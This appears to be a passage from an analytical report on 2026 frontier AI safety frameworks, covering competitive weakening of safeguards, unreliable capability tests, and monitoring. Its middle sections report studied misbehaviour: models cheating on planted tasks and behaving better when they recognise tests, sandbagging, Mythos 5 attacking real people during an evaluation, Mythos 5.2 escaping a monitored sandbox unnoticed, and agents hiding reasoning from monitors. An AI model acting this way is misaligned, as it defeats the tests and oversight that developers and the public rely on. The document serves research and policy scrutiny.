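Biological weapons are again a good example, because all three companies assess them. The following sequence is hypothetical, but the companies' published rules would allow each step.

1. A developer with no serious framework releases a model that gives novices real help with a known biological weapon. Its filters miss most of the dangerous requests.
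2. Google has an equally capable model with strong filters, which also block some legitimate research. It reasons that anyone it turns away can use the other model, so it releases its own with weaker filters.
3. OpenAI now finds two such models on the market. It confirms what the first developer did, announces an adjustment, and weakens its own filters to a level that is still stricter than the first developer's.
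4. Anthropic is considering a more advanced model, one that could stand in for a world-leading weapons specialist. It has promised to extend its existing protections to this threat, but only recommends the stronger ones. Its risk report describes three competitors with weak safeguards, and its board and trustees approve the release.
5. When any of the companies assesses its next model, weak safeguards are normal.

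The total risk can rise even if every company is honest and follows the rules. Suppose the first release puts the yearly chance of a serious attack at 5%, and each of the next three adds half a percentage point. Each company can fairly call its own contribution small, but together they have raised the chance to 6.5%. OpenAI's promise not to increase the overall risk meaningfully doesn't prevent this, because OpenAI measures its half point against a baseline that already includes Google's.

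OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the other developer limits the damage, because OpenAI can't lower its safeguards all the way to that developer's level. But the least careful developer still determines how far OpenAI may lower them.

Whether the comparison is sound depends on how easily an attacker could use the other model. If the first developer has published its model's weights, attackers can use the model very easily and will always be able to, since nobody can recall the weights. Strict filters elsewhere would then hinder honest users somewhat and protect few people. This is the strongest argument for a marginal risk clause, and any plausible framework needs some way to deal with this situation. The argument is much weaker if the first developer runs the model on its own servers, because it could repair its filters the following week. By then Google and OpenAI would have weakened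 theirs, and each could cite the other's weaker filters as the reason not to restore its own.

None of the clauses requires a company to weaken its safeguards. Companies can also lead one another to strengthen them, as happened when OpenAI adopted its pair of reports, and Anthropic's commitment to match better safeguards would encourage more of this. However, copying a rival's stronger safeguard usually costs money, while copying a weaker one saves money and pleases customers.

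### Anthropic's argument for the change

Williams and Freund read Anthropic's old promise about its own models as implying that it would pause if it couldn't keep their risk acceptable. Anthropic now considers its own models' risk the wrong target, because what matters to society is the total risk from everyone's models. If one careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said in its July 2026 policy that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

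The argument holds only if a pause by Anthropic would not slow its competitors and Anthropic's continued presence at the frontier reduces the risk by more than its own models add. Neither condition is obviously true. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and might have prompted governments or other companies to act. They say a risk report that describes the danger as unacceptable but still justifies a release would get a much weaker reaction.

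Another problem is that any developer can make the same argument. OpenAI and Google could each regard themselves as the careful company that must stay in the race, and so could a company that wrongly believes it is careful. If all of them accept the reasoning, none of them stops. Anthropic would probably agree, since it proposes that third parties hold every developer to the same standard. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic should then be pushing harder for regulation than it is.

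Williams and Freund began with a "rather negative" view of the change but came round to it. They had never thought Anthropic very likely to pause, and the old promise already had an escape clause. Keeping the promise and then using the clause would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger enormously expensive safeguards. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of what the company will do, along with regular risk reports that cover some models used only inside the company. They note that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place. Their reservations are that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, and that it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

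Under its old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors were careless. Under the new one, it starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors are careful or far behind. With perfect information, the two policies might often lead to the same level of protection. But Anthropic admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell which situation it is in. In those cases, the old policy kept the stronger safeguards in place, while the new one does not oblige Anthropic to add them.

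Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. OpenAI has the first big opportunity to do this, because when it revises its Preparedness Framework it will have to keep or drop its promise to stay stricter than the rival it is citing.

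## Can the companies detect a dangerous model in time?

Most rules in a safety framework apply only after the company has noticed, through tests or monitoring, that a model is dangerous. Both methods became less reliable in 2026, for reasons that have little to do with how careful any one company is.

### From a test score to a decision

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone start an epidemic, or wait a year to see whether it could run a research team. Testers therefore choose tasks that stand in for the threat, such as questions about laboratory work or programming jobs that would take an expert several days. They try to get the model's best performance and compare its score with an alert level, leaving a margin for what a later version or a more resourceful user might add, and then somebody decides whether the model counts as dangerous.

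Tests can overstate or understate a model's danger, depending on the tasks chosen. A model may answer examination questions about viruses perfectly and still be no use to an unskilled amateur, or it may help in a way that no tester thought of. Another problem in 2026 has been that the tasks are too easy. In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, so METR couldn't set a limit. It instead concluded, reasonably, from the trend in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

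Weak prompts can hide a model's full ability, and cheating can make it look more capable than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, built a monitor to catch models cheating in its evaluations. AISI treats the number of cases found as a minimum because the monitor may miss some. A model that cheats hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to measure, though its willingness to cheat is worth knowing about.

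The alert level is also a judgement, since Google may base it on expert opinion as well as test results. When a model reaches an alert level, Google studies how close the model is to the dangerous level. If it finds the model "distant" and the risk seems acceptable, it may change the alert level. This makes sense if the test was too easy, because staff soon ignore alerts that go off constantly. But a company that had grown used to alarming scores could make the same change, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

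The margin has to last until the next full assessment. Google decides whether an updated model needs one by checking factors such as its size and its scores on general benchmarks, and sometimes by running a lighter version of the danger tests. If those checks miss a new ability, the margin can run out without anyone knowing.

Anthropic's reports on automated research show how much can depend on the final judgement. In February 2026 the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Models scored too near the top on most of its autonomy tests for the results to distinguish between them, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR noted in its review. METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected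 the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence had since appeared, including METR's own tests of the model.

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after METR had been given much fuller access, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The threshold can't give much advance warning if experts with inside access are still unsure months later whether a model has crossed it.

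### What a low score is worth

Testing can show that a model is able to do a dangerous task, but a failed attempt shows only that the model didn't succeed on that occasion, with those prompts and tools.

Suppose testers think there is an even chance that a model has some dangerous ability. A model with the ability will complete their test task 70% of the time, and a model without it will do so by luck 2% of the time. If the model succeeds, the probability that it has the ability rises to about 97%, but if it fails, the probability falls only to about 23%. If the testers were worse at drawing out the ability than they believed, and a model that had it would succeed only 40% of the time, a success would still raise the probability to about 95%, but a failure would lower it only to about 38%.

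Companies rely on the weaker kind of evidence whenever their frameworks let a model through. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that several companies confuse a model's measured ability with its real ability. They reviewed frameworks from 2025 and earlier and inserted the words they thought were missing, so that Google's rules covered models that "{we assess to} pose risks". Google's 2026 framework is more careful in places and refers to what an assessment "indicates". But in its rule for letting models through, Google still assumes that a model below every threshold "should not possess the capabilities" needed for serious harm.

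### Testing what a model can do and what it chooses to do

The tests described so far measure capability. Developers also run behavioural tests, which give a model an opportunity to cheat, deceive or exceed its instructions, and record whether it does. A low capability score is informative only if the model tried, and good behaviour only if the model would have behaved the same way outside the test.

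Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, undermines the first kind of test. In December 2025, AISI reported that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there was no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS. Researchers are still working out how to detect sandbagging, and AISI published a study of ten possible methods that same month.

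*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, can undermine tests of both ability and behavior. A model would need this awareness to hide an ability during tests or to behave well only when observed. It could do either without a long-standing plan to deceive anyone, because training may have taught it which answers earn good marks in situations that look like tests.

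In a small experiment in November, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave two Anthropic models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, then repeated it with an extra line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line barely affected Claude Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it, but Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the comparison used one task. Across a wider set of planted temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next best model, but it exploited flaws in the scoring system of an ordinary programming task. A developer who tested it only with obvious traps would therefore overestimate how well it behaves.

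Models can also make the opposite mistake. Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the task during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In these, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise counting bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that nothing is real. That seems right, because a developer who excuses such behaviour has to trust the model to know when it is in a simulation.

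Evaluation awareness is likely to affect every frontier developer at about the same time, because it draws on abilities that all of them want to improve. Customers want a model that notices a missing file or an odd email, and the same ability helps it notice an artificial test environment. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In AISI's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. A company could make its own tests more realistic, but its competitors would still have the problem, and the company would have it again when its next model noticed smaller clues.

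### What the tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 show

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November 2026, is the best-documented case so far. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI tested a version before release, and in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

Anthropic's own figure is lower because it measures something narrower. In an automated audit, an AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company with measuring this and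 admitting that it affects confidence in the model's safety, but objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the rest of the results.

Those other results look good. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, Help Net Security reported in November. According to the same article, Anthropic thinks the model's suspicion that it is being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The improvement could come from better training or from the model becoming better at recognising tests. Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed about which of these explained the better behaviour of models newer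 than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The 96% can be read more hopefully. A model that suspects a test almost everywhere may also suspect one in ordinary use, and its behaviour in tests would then be a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere. Evaluation awareness damages a behavioural test only to the extent that the model can tell tests from ordinary use, or believes it can. Anthropic's constitution takes a related approach by asking Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". If training achieved that, awareness wouldn't matter. But the company would have to confirm its success by a method that didn't depend on the model being unaware of the test, and what happened with Mythos 5 is a reason not to be reassured by constant suspicion.

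### Monitoring as the second detector

If tests before release miss a danger, all three companies hope to catch it by monitoring. Usually, one AI system reviews another's actions, the reasoning it writes as it works, or both, and can then block an action or alert a person. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) calls a model monitorable to the extent that somebody can catch it doing something undesirable.

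Monitoring has one large advantage over testing because it covers the model's real work. Nobody has to invent a realistic situation, and a model that dismisses the situation as artificial will sometimes be wrong. Written reasoning is especially useful because it may reveal an intention before the model acts. 凤凰网 reports that in several cases where OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with records or oversight of their own work, their reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it.

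It is unclear how much longer this will last. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 interviews with experts to describe how oversight might deteriorate. By December, Taylor and colleagues had tested new models and found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Three of AISI's results, 凤凰网 reports, bear on how much a monitor can see:

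- Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The most that any earlier model had managed was about 6 minutes' worth. A monitor that reads reasoning learns little about work that a model can do without writing any.
- Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often it happens in normal use.
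- AISI asked models to try to get out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alert in 45% of the attempts it made. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%.

The 45% figure comes from AISI's test of a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of all runs. If the model refused equally often in that sandbox, it got out unnoticed in about one run in six. The test also doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 would try to escape without being asked. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

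AISI still thinks monitoring is useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that nobody understands their limits well.

The companies' own findings agree with this. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked decline for Astra. OpenAI has also found that its agents write much less reasoning when they know a monitor is watching, so monitoring can suffer from the same problem as testing. Some of the damage may come from training, as Shah and colleagues feared. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August document, has a heading that refers to exposing models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". When a grader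 can see a model's reasoning and its scores are used to train the model, the model may learn to write reasoning that graders like.

Monitoring also fails for ordinary reasons. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed to notice a gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse for eleven months, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. METR reported in October that they had found several gaps, and that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they began. A company can fix faults like these once somebody finds them, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs for its most capable models. The decline that AISI measured is harder to fix because it comes from the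 models. It would weaken monitoring at all three companies even if every monitor worked as intended.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of the review's conclusions.

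The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They described the Risk Report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

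In Anthropic's defence, the conclusion didn't need very good evidence, because a model that can't do much damage is fairly safe even if nobody can prove that it is aligned. METR has now agreed with several of Anthropic's low ratings after criticising the reasoning behind them. But each new model weakens the argument from limited capability, and Anthropic needs capability tests to know when it no longer applies. Those tests have been running out of hard enough tasks. If they fail to show when limited capability stops being the main protection, Anthropic will be relying on alignment tests and monitoring that METR didn't consider strong enough to support the conclusion on their own.

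### Can a model subvert its own test?

Collman and colleagues wrote their critique for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though they speak only for themselves. They compare AI companies with industries such as nuclear power, where regulators demand a deep understanding of the plant and enough redundancy to survive unforeseen failures. Those industries also have the advantage that the system under assessment, such as a reactor, "cannot actively subvert the assessment itself" by running more safely during an inspection.

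Their argument is strongest when a model is much more capable than the last one, because that is when the company most needs its tests and when the model is most likely to be able to underperform on purpose. They suspect that a dangerous ability may be detectable only for a short time before a model learns to conceal it, and say nobody can rule out that a model could conceal it from the start. They credit Anthropic with looking for precursors, which are abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. More broadly, they object that none of the frameworks they read considered how likely the company was to miss something or made allowance for that risk.

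The companies have three main replies, and each deals with part of the problem.

Companies can treat a model as dangerous when they are unsure, as OpenAI did with Astra, but a model that underperformed convincingly might not raise any doubt. Saturated tests are a different problem. If testers can no longer rule out danger for any strong new model, the company must either apply its strictest safeguards every time or find another basis for calling a model safe. Using the strictest safeguards every time would be cautious but very expensive, so companies will be under pressure to find another basis.

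The companies can also let outsiders check, which helps against wishful thinking and plain mistakes, such as the miscounted survey answer. Access has improved, as METR's November work drew on extensive private data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues that companies' claims are still too vague to verify. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the investigators as well. None of this stops a model from recognising an outsider's test. If METR, AISI and Anthropic all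 test the same model and it recognises every test, their agreement may be little better evidence than a single result.

The last reply is to combine different kinds of evidence. Anthropic gives four grounds for believing that its models don't have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, its knowledge of how it trained the current models, and its tests of those models. Anthropic considers hidden misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely" based on each ground alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

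That step is sound if the grounds would fail for different reasons. Experience with earlier models came largely from testing and monitoring them, so if those models also behaved better when they noticed a test, the first ground would fail along with the last. Knowledge of the training is more independent, because staff can examine what they rewarded without questioning the model. Google also uses its own research pace as evidence, which has a similar strength, because a model would have to hold back in useful work as well as in tests to mislead the company.

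Tests on deliberately misaligned models come closest to providing the number that Collman and colleagues want. If auditors who don't know what is wrong with such a model find the fault nine times out of ten, the company can estimate that it misses that kind of fault about one time in ten. The estimate may be too optimistic for misalignment that arises by accident in a more capable model, because people can only plant faults they have thought of.

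## Will progress be slow enough for the companies to respond?

A company that detects a dangerous model still needs time to build safeguards for it. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have enough time, but for different reasons. Google DeepMind expects models' abilities to grow in step with computing power and research. OpenAI expects to learn from each model it releases how to handle the next one, and Anthropic expects a report every few months to be frequent enough. Any one of these expectations could prove wrong even if the others are correct.

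### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

Google DeepMind assumes approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if the inputs grew quickly.

The premise also allows for some sudden gains. Google DeepMind thinks it could cope with one if the model didn't go from complete inability to reliable success, the gain affected only a narrow skill, and such gains were rare. A model that suddenly excels at one part of a task usually still can't do the rest, and a company can mount an emergency response now and then.

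The history of technology is part of the case for the premise. When thousands of people work on a problem, they divide it into many smaller ones, and a breakthrough on one rarely transforms the whole because the others still limit progress. Large jumps have been rare. Results on broad tests of AI have mostly followed this pattern. Researchers have predicted a model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Single tasks are less predictable, but Google DeepMind found only a few on which a model had gone from guessing to scoring above 90%. In the two cases it describes, the better model had used roughly ten times as much computing power or more, so a developer who tested at smaller steps might have anticipated the improvement.

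Samuel Albanie, who helped write the paper that sets out the premise, discussed it on the podcast AXRP (2025) together with the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. The two ideas seem to conflict, since runaway acceleration would look like a jump in calendar time. Albanie and his co-authors reply in the paper that AI would also be doing much of the safety work by then, so a month would bring more analysis and preparation as well as more progress. Their reply depends on AI speeding up safety work about as much as everything else, which they concede is hard to predict in the longer term.

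Mowshowitz (2025), in *On Google's Safety Plan*, praises Google DeepMind for stating its assumptions but calls this one "scary as all hell". He gives weight to the historical argument, but he thinks GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were already fairly sudden jumps, at least for people outside OpenAI, and he expects larger ones once AI is improving AI. He also asks how big, frequent or general an advance would have to be before Google DeepMind accepted that the premise had failed. The company describes its conditions without giving numerical thresholds, so two of its researchers could look at the same new model and disagree about whether the premise still held.

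Mowshowitz's most practical complaint is that Google DeepMind has planned too little for the possibility that this premise is wrong. The company argues that protecting against every possible leap in ability is impractical. Mowshowitz accepts that such a plan can't be detailed, but he wants the company to settle in advance who may raise the alarm and what happens afterwards, because there would be little time and strong pressure to carry on. He is right about this even if the premise is probably true, because a company can decide who is allowed to switch off a future model without knowing what the model will be able to do.

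### Jumps, speed and thresholds

People often describe three quite different situations as "sudden progress".

If a small increase in computing power or research produces a jump in capability, tests of the old model reveal little about the new one. Google DeepMind assumes that general abilities won't jump in this way, but it acknowledges that somebody outside the company might discover a way of using an existing model that makes it much more capable. Users would then have an ability that nobody had tested, even though the developer hadn't trained anything new.

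Progress can also be smooth but very fast, as when each model is only slightly better than the last but a new one arrives every few weeks. Staff may then know almost exactly what is coming and still not have time to prepare for it.

A smooth trend can also cross a dangerous level unexpectedly. Suppose an attack on a well-defended network takes 20 steps, and failing at any step ruins it. A model that completes each step 80% of the time will carry out the whole attack about 1% of the time. Its success rate for the whole attack rises to 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. Anyone measuring only complete attacks would see almost nothing for years and then a serious threat, even though performance on single steps had improved steadily.

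Google DeepMind finds this kind of arithmetic somewhat reassuring. The harms it worries about most involve complex plans, so a model must become very reliable before it can cause them. This gives companies more time to respond, but in the example most of the protection disappears as the model's reliability on each step rises from 95% to 99%. The company also acknowledges that researchers often find a measure that improves smoothly only after being surprised by a change in the measure that matters.

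Behaviour may change more abruptly than ability. Mowshowitz expects sudden shifts when new strategies start to work. For example, a model has little reason to try deceiving its monitor until it has a fair chance of success. A steady rise in ability therefore doesn't guarantee that a small accident will come before a large one.

If progress is continuous, the companies will also have to respond in a less familiar world. The essay *Continuity Assumptions* points out that people who expect a sudden leap usually imagine it happening while politics is still much like today's. Gradual progress gives AI time to change politics and ordinary life before the most powerful systems arrive. The companies would get more warning, but some of the institutions they expect to help them may have changed by then.

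### What OpenAI and Anthropic assume instead

OpenAI once thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, would arrive at a single moment. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It therefore releases models gradually and studies how people use them.

For this to work, problems have to appear in ordinary use while they are still small, and the lessons have to apply to the next model. The public also needs access to something close to the company's best system. Holding back a dangerous model is sensible, but then fewer people can discover what it can do. Google DeepMind has a similar difficulty because it relies on its users to find abilities that its staff have missed.

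Anthropic schedules its reporting by the calendar, with a risk report every three to six months and a 30-day limit for the extra analyses it writes between reports. This schedule could be too slow even if Google DeepMind is right that AI abilities rise smoothly with the amount of research. If AI made research much faster, abilities could still change enormously between two reports.

All three companies have a threshold meant to catch this acceleration:

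| Developer | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI progress reaches twice its earlier rate |
| OpenAI | A new generation of model takes one fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress is substantially faster than historical rates |

Anthropic's threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, so a company could be well past one and far short of the other. To meet OpenAI's threshold, the speed test for its Critical level, a generation of improvement such as the step from o1 to o3 would have to take only about four weeks. If OpenAI waited three months to be sure that the pace would last, it would build about three more generations in that time. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a lagging indicator, and a model that works as a superhuman research scientist would also count as Critical, without any wait. Google DeepMind's wording lets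 the company decide how much acceleration is "substantial", so it can act early if it is worried, or late if it isn't.

The next table shows how much earlier progress would fit into Anthropic's deadlines at different speeds.

| Speed of progress | In 30 days | In three months | In six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the earlier pace | 2 months' worth | 6 months' worth | 12 months' worth |
| Three times | 3 months' worth | 9 months' worth | 18 months' worth |
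| Five times | 5 months' worth | 15 months' worth | 30 months' worth |

If progress were five times faster, the six months between reports would cover two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace. Even an extra analysis that met the 30-day limit could be behind by what used to be five months of progress. Anthropic could publish more often, but its staff would have less time to investigate each model.

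### Has the acceleration begun?

Anthropic may already have reached the lowest speed in the table. METR recently estimated that the company is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from these figures that AI alone is speeding up progress about 1.7 times, slightly short of doubling it.

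Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, which published the detailed forecast scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. They found that a speed-up of 1.7 times was five months ahead of the scenario, and they shortened their forecasts sharply. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Before METR's estimate, even the member who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

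If they are right, Anthropic will publish only two to four more regular reports before the end of the year in which such a system is likely to appear. But the forecast depends heavily on one estimate with a wide range, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain mistakes, though they doubted any would overturn the main conclusion. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, which is the bottom of METR's range, Anthropic's existing schedule would be only slightly strained.

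Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety at Google DeepMind and is the first author of its paper, told Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in December 2025 that he expected a slower transition. Shah thinks the first automated researchers will be expensive and inefficient, so it should take years to get from them to explosive progress. He also expects people to foresee most problems, because they can already work on problems such as how to oversee systems more capable than themselves. But he sees some risk that methods will stop working when AI first becomes powerful enough to take over.

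METR's later estimate is consistent with Shah's view, because a doubling could be the start of the years he described. He and Lifland's group disagree about what happens after a doubling. A threshold set there gives useful warning if automated research stays expensive for several years, but leaves very little time to respond if the research becomes cheap within months.

### Is progress smooth?

METR's best-known measure of progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a success rate of about 50%. METR measures length by how long a human expert would take. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the time horizon for software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and in January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would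 reach about 24 hours.

Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate for it was about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought her forecast was much too conservative.

It is hard to tell whether this was a jump, because METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the old trend had continued, the time horizon would have risen from five hours to about six and a half. The interval includes both that increase and a thirteenfold one. Cotra says that METR had few very long tasks, that it had often guessed how long people would take on them, and that models were close to solving the whole set. It is hardest to check whether progress is continuous when models are strongest, which is also when the companies most need it to be.

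The scale also causes problems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in the two-to-30-minute range would look like a large one on METR's graph. Outside that range, the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time is close to a straight line, so this distortion probably doesn't explain the gains of recent models, whose time horizons are far longer than 30 minutes.

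METR published a new version in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

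That unevenness supports Google DeepMind's argument about bottlenecks. A model that writes excellent code but chooses poor research questions can't replace a research team, however fast its coding improves. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. But the bottleneck would stop protecting people if a better training method gave models good judgement. The coding skill they already had would suddenly become much more useful, and overall progress could speed up without a comparable gain in coding.

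The evidence so far shows rapid progress but no unmistakable jump in general ability. The companies can reasonably plan for progress to continue without jumps, but they should also prepare for one, because their best measurements might not reveal it until well after it had happened.

### What OpenAI did when Astra reached the threshold

Slower progress helps only if companies use the extra time to respond. OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 is the clearest example so far of a developer acting on its own threshold.

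OpenAI had little notice that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level. On the night of 6 August, it concluded from expert opinion and a few days of evaluations that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. It told the public the next day, and a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had also voluntarily informed the administration. Astra's underlying skills may not have jumped. Like the model in the 20-step example, it could have improved steadily until it was reliable enough to cross the threshold.

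The stricter controls OpenAI announced included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of those controls, and it is debatable whether this kept its promise to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI could argue that it had now specified its safeguards and that the remaining work complied with them. A stricter reader would expect the company to stop everything until it had tested whether those safeguards were good enough.

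The restrictions still delayed OpenAI's work. Besides the two-week training pause and the hold on its largest run, the company still had a significant number of other jobs waiting for safer computing environments on 18 August, and it moved safety research to the front of the queue. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the training pause as the company's first pause of any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

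However, OpenAI had already had another warning in July, when its models broke into Hugging Face, and had restricted some work afterwards. It told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the break-in, but acknowledged that it had made them more urgent. Nobody can know how much OpenAI would have paused because of a worrying test result alone. Managers find it easier to justify a delay after an embarrassing accident, but the most dangerous model might not cause a smaller accident first.

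OpenAI's warning also didn't lead its main rival, Anthropic, to pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Both companies were slowing some releases, but neither was stopping.

When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, it also said it would release Astra soon. During testing, Astra had found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them in an attack. OpenAI decided to give Astra's strongest cyber features only to a small group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). It warned other customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even on tasks unrelated to security. It also acknowledged that some businesses and agencies would lose help they could have used to defend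 themselves.

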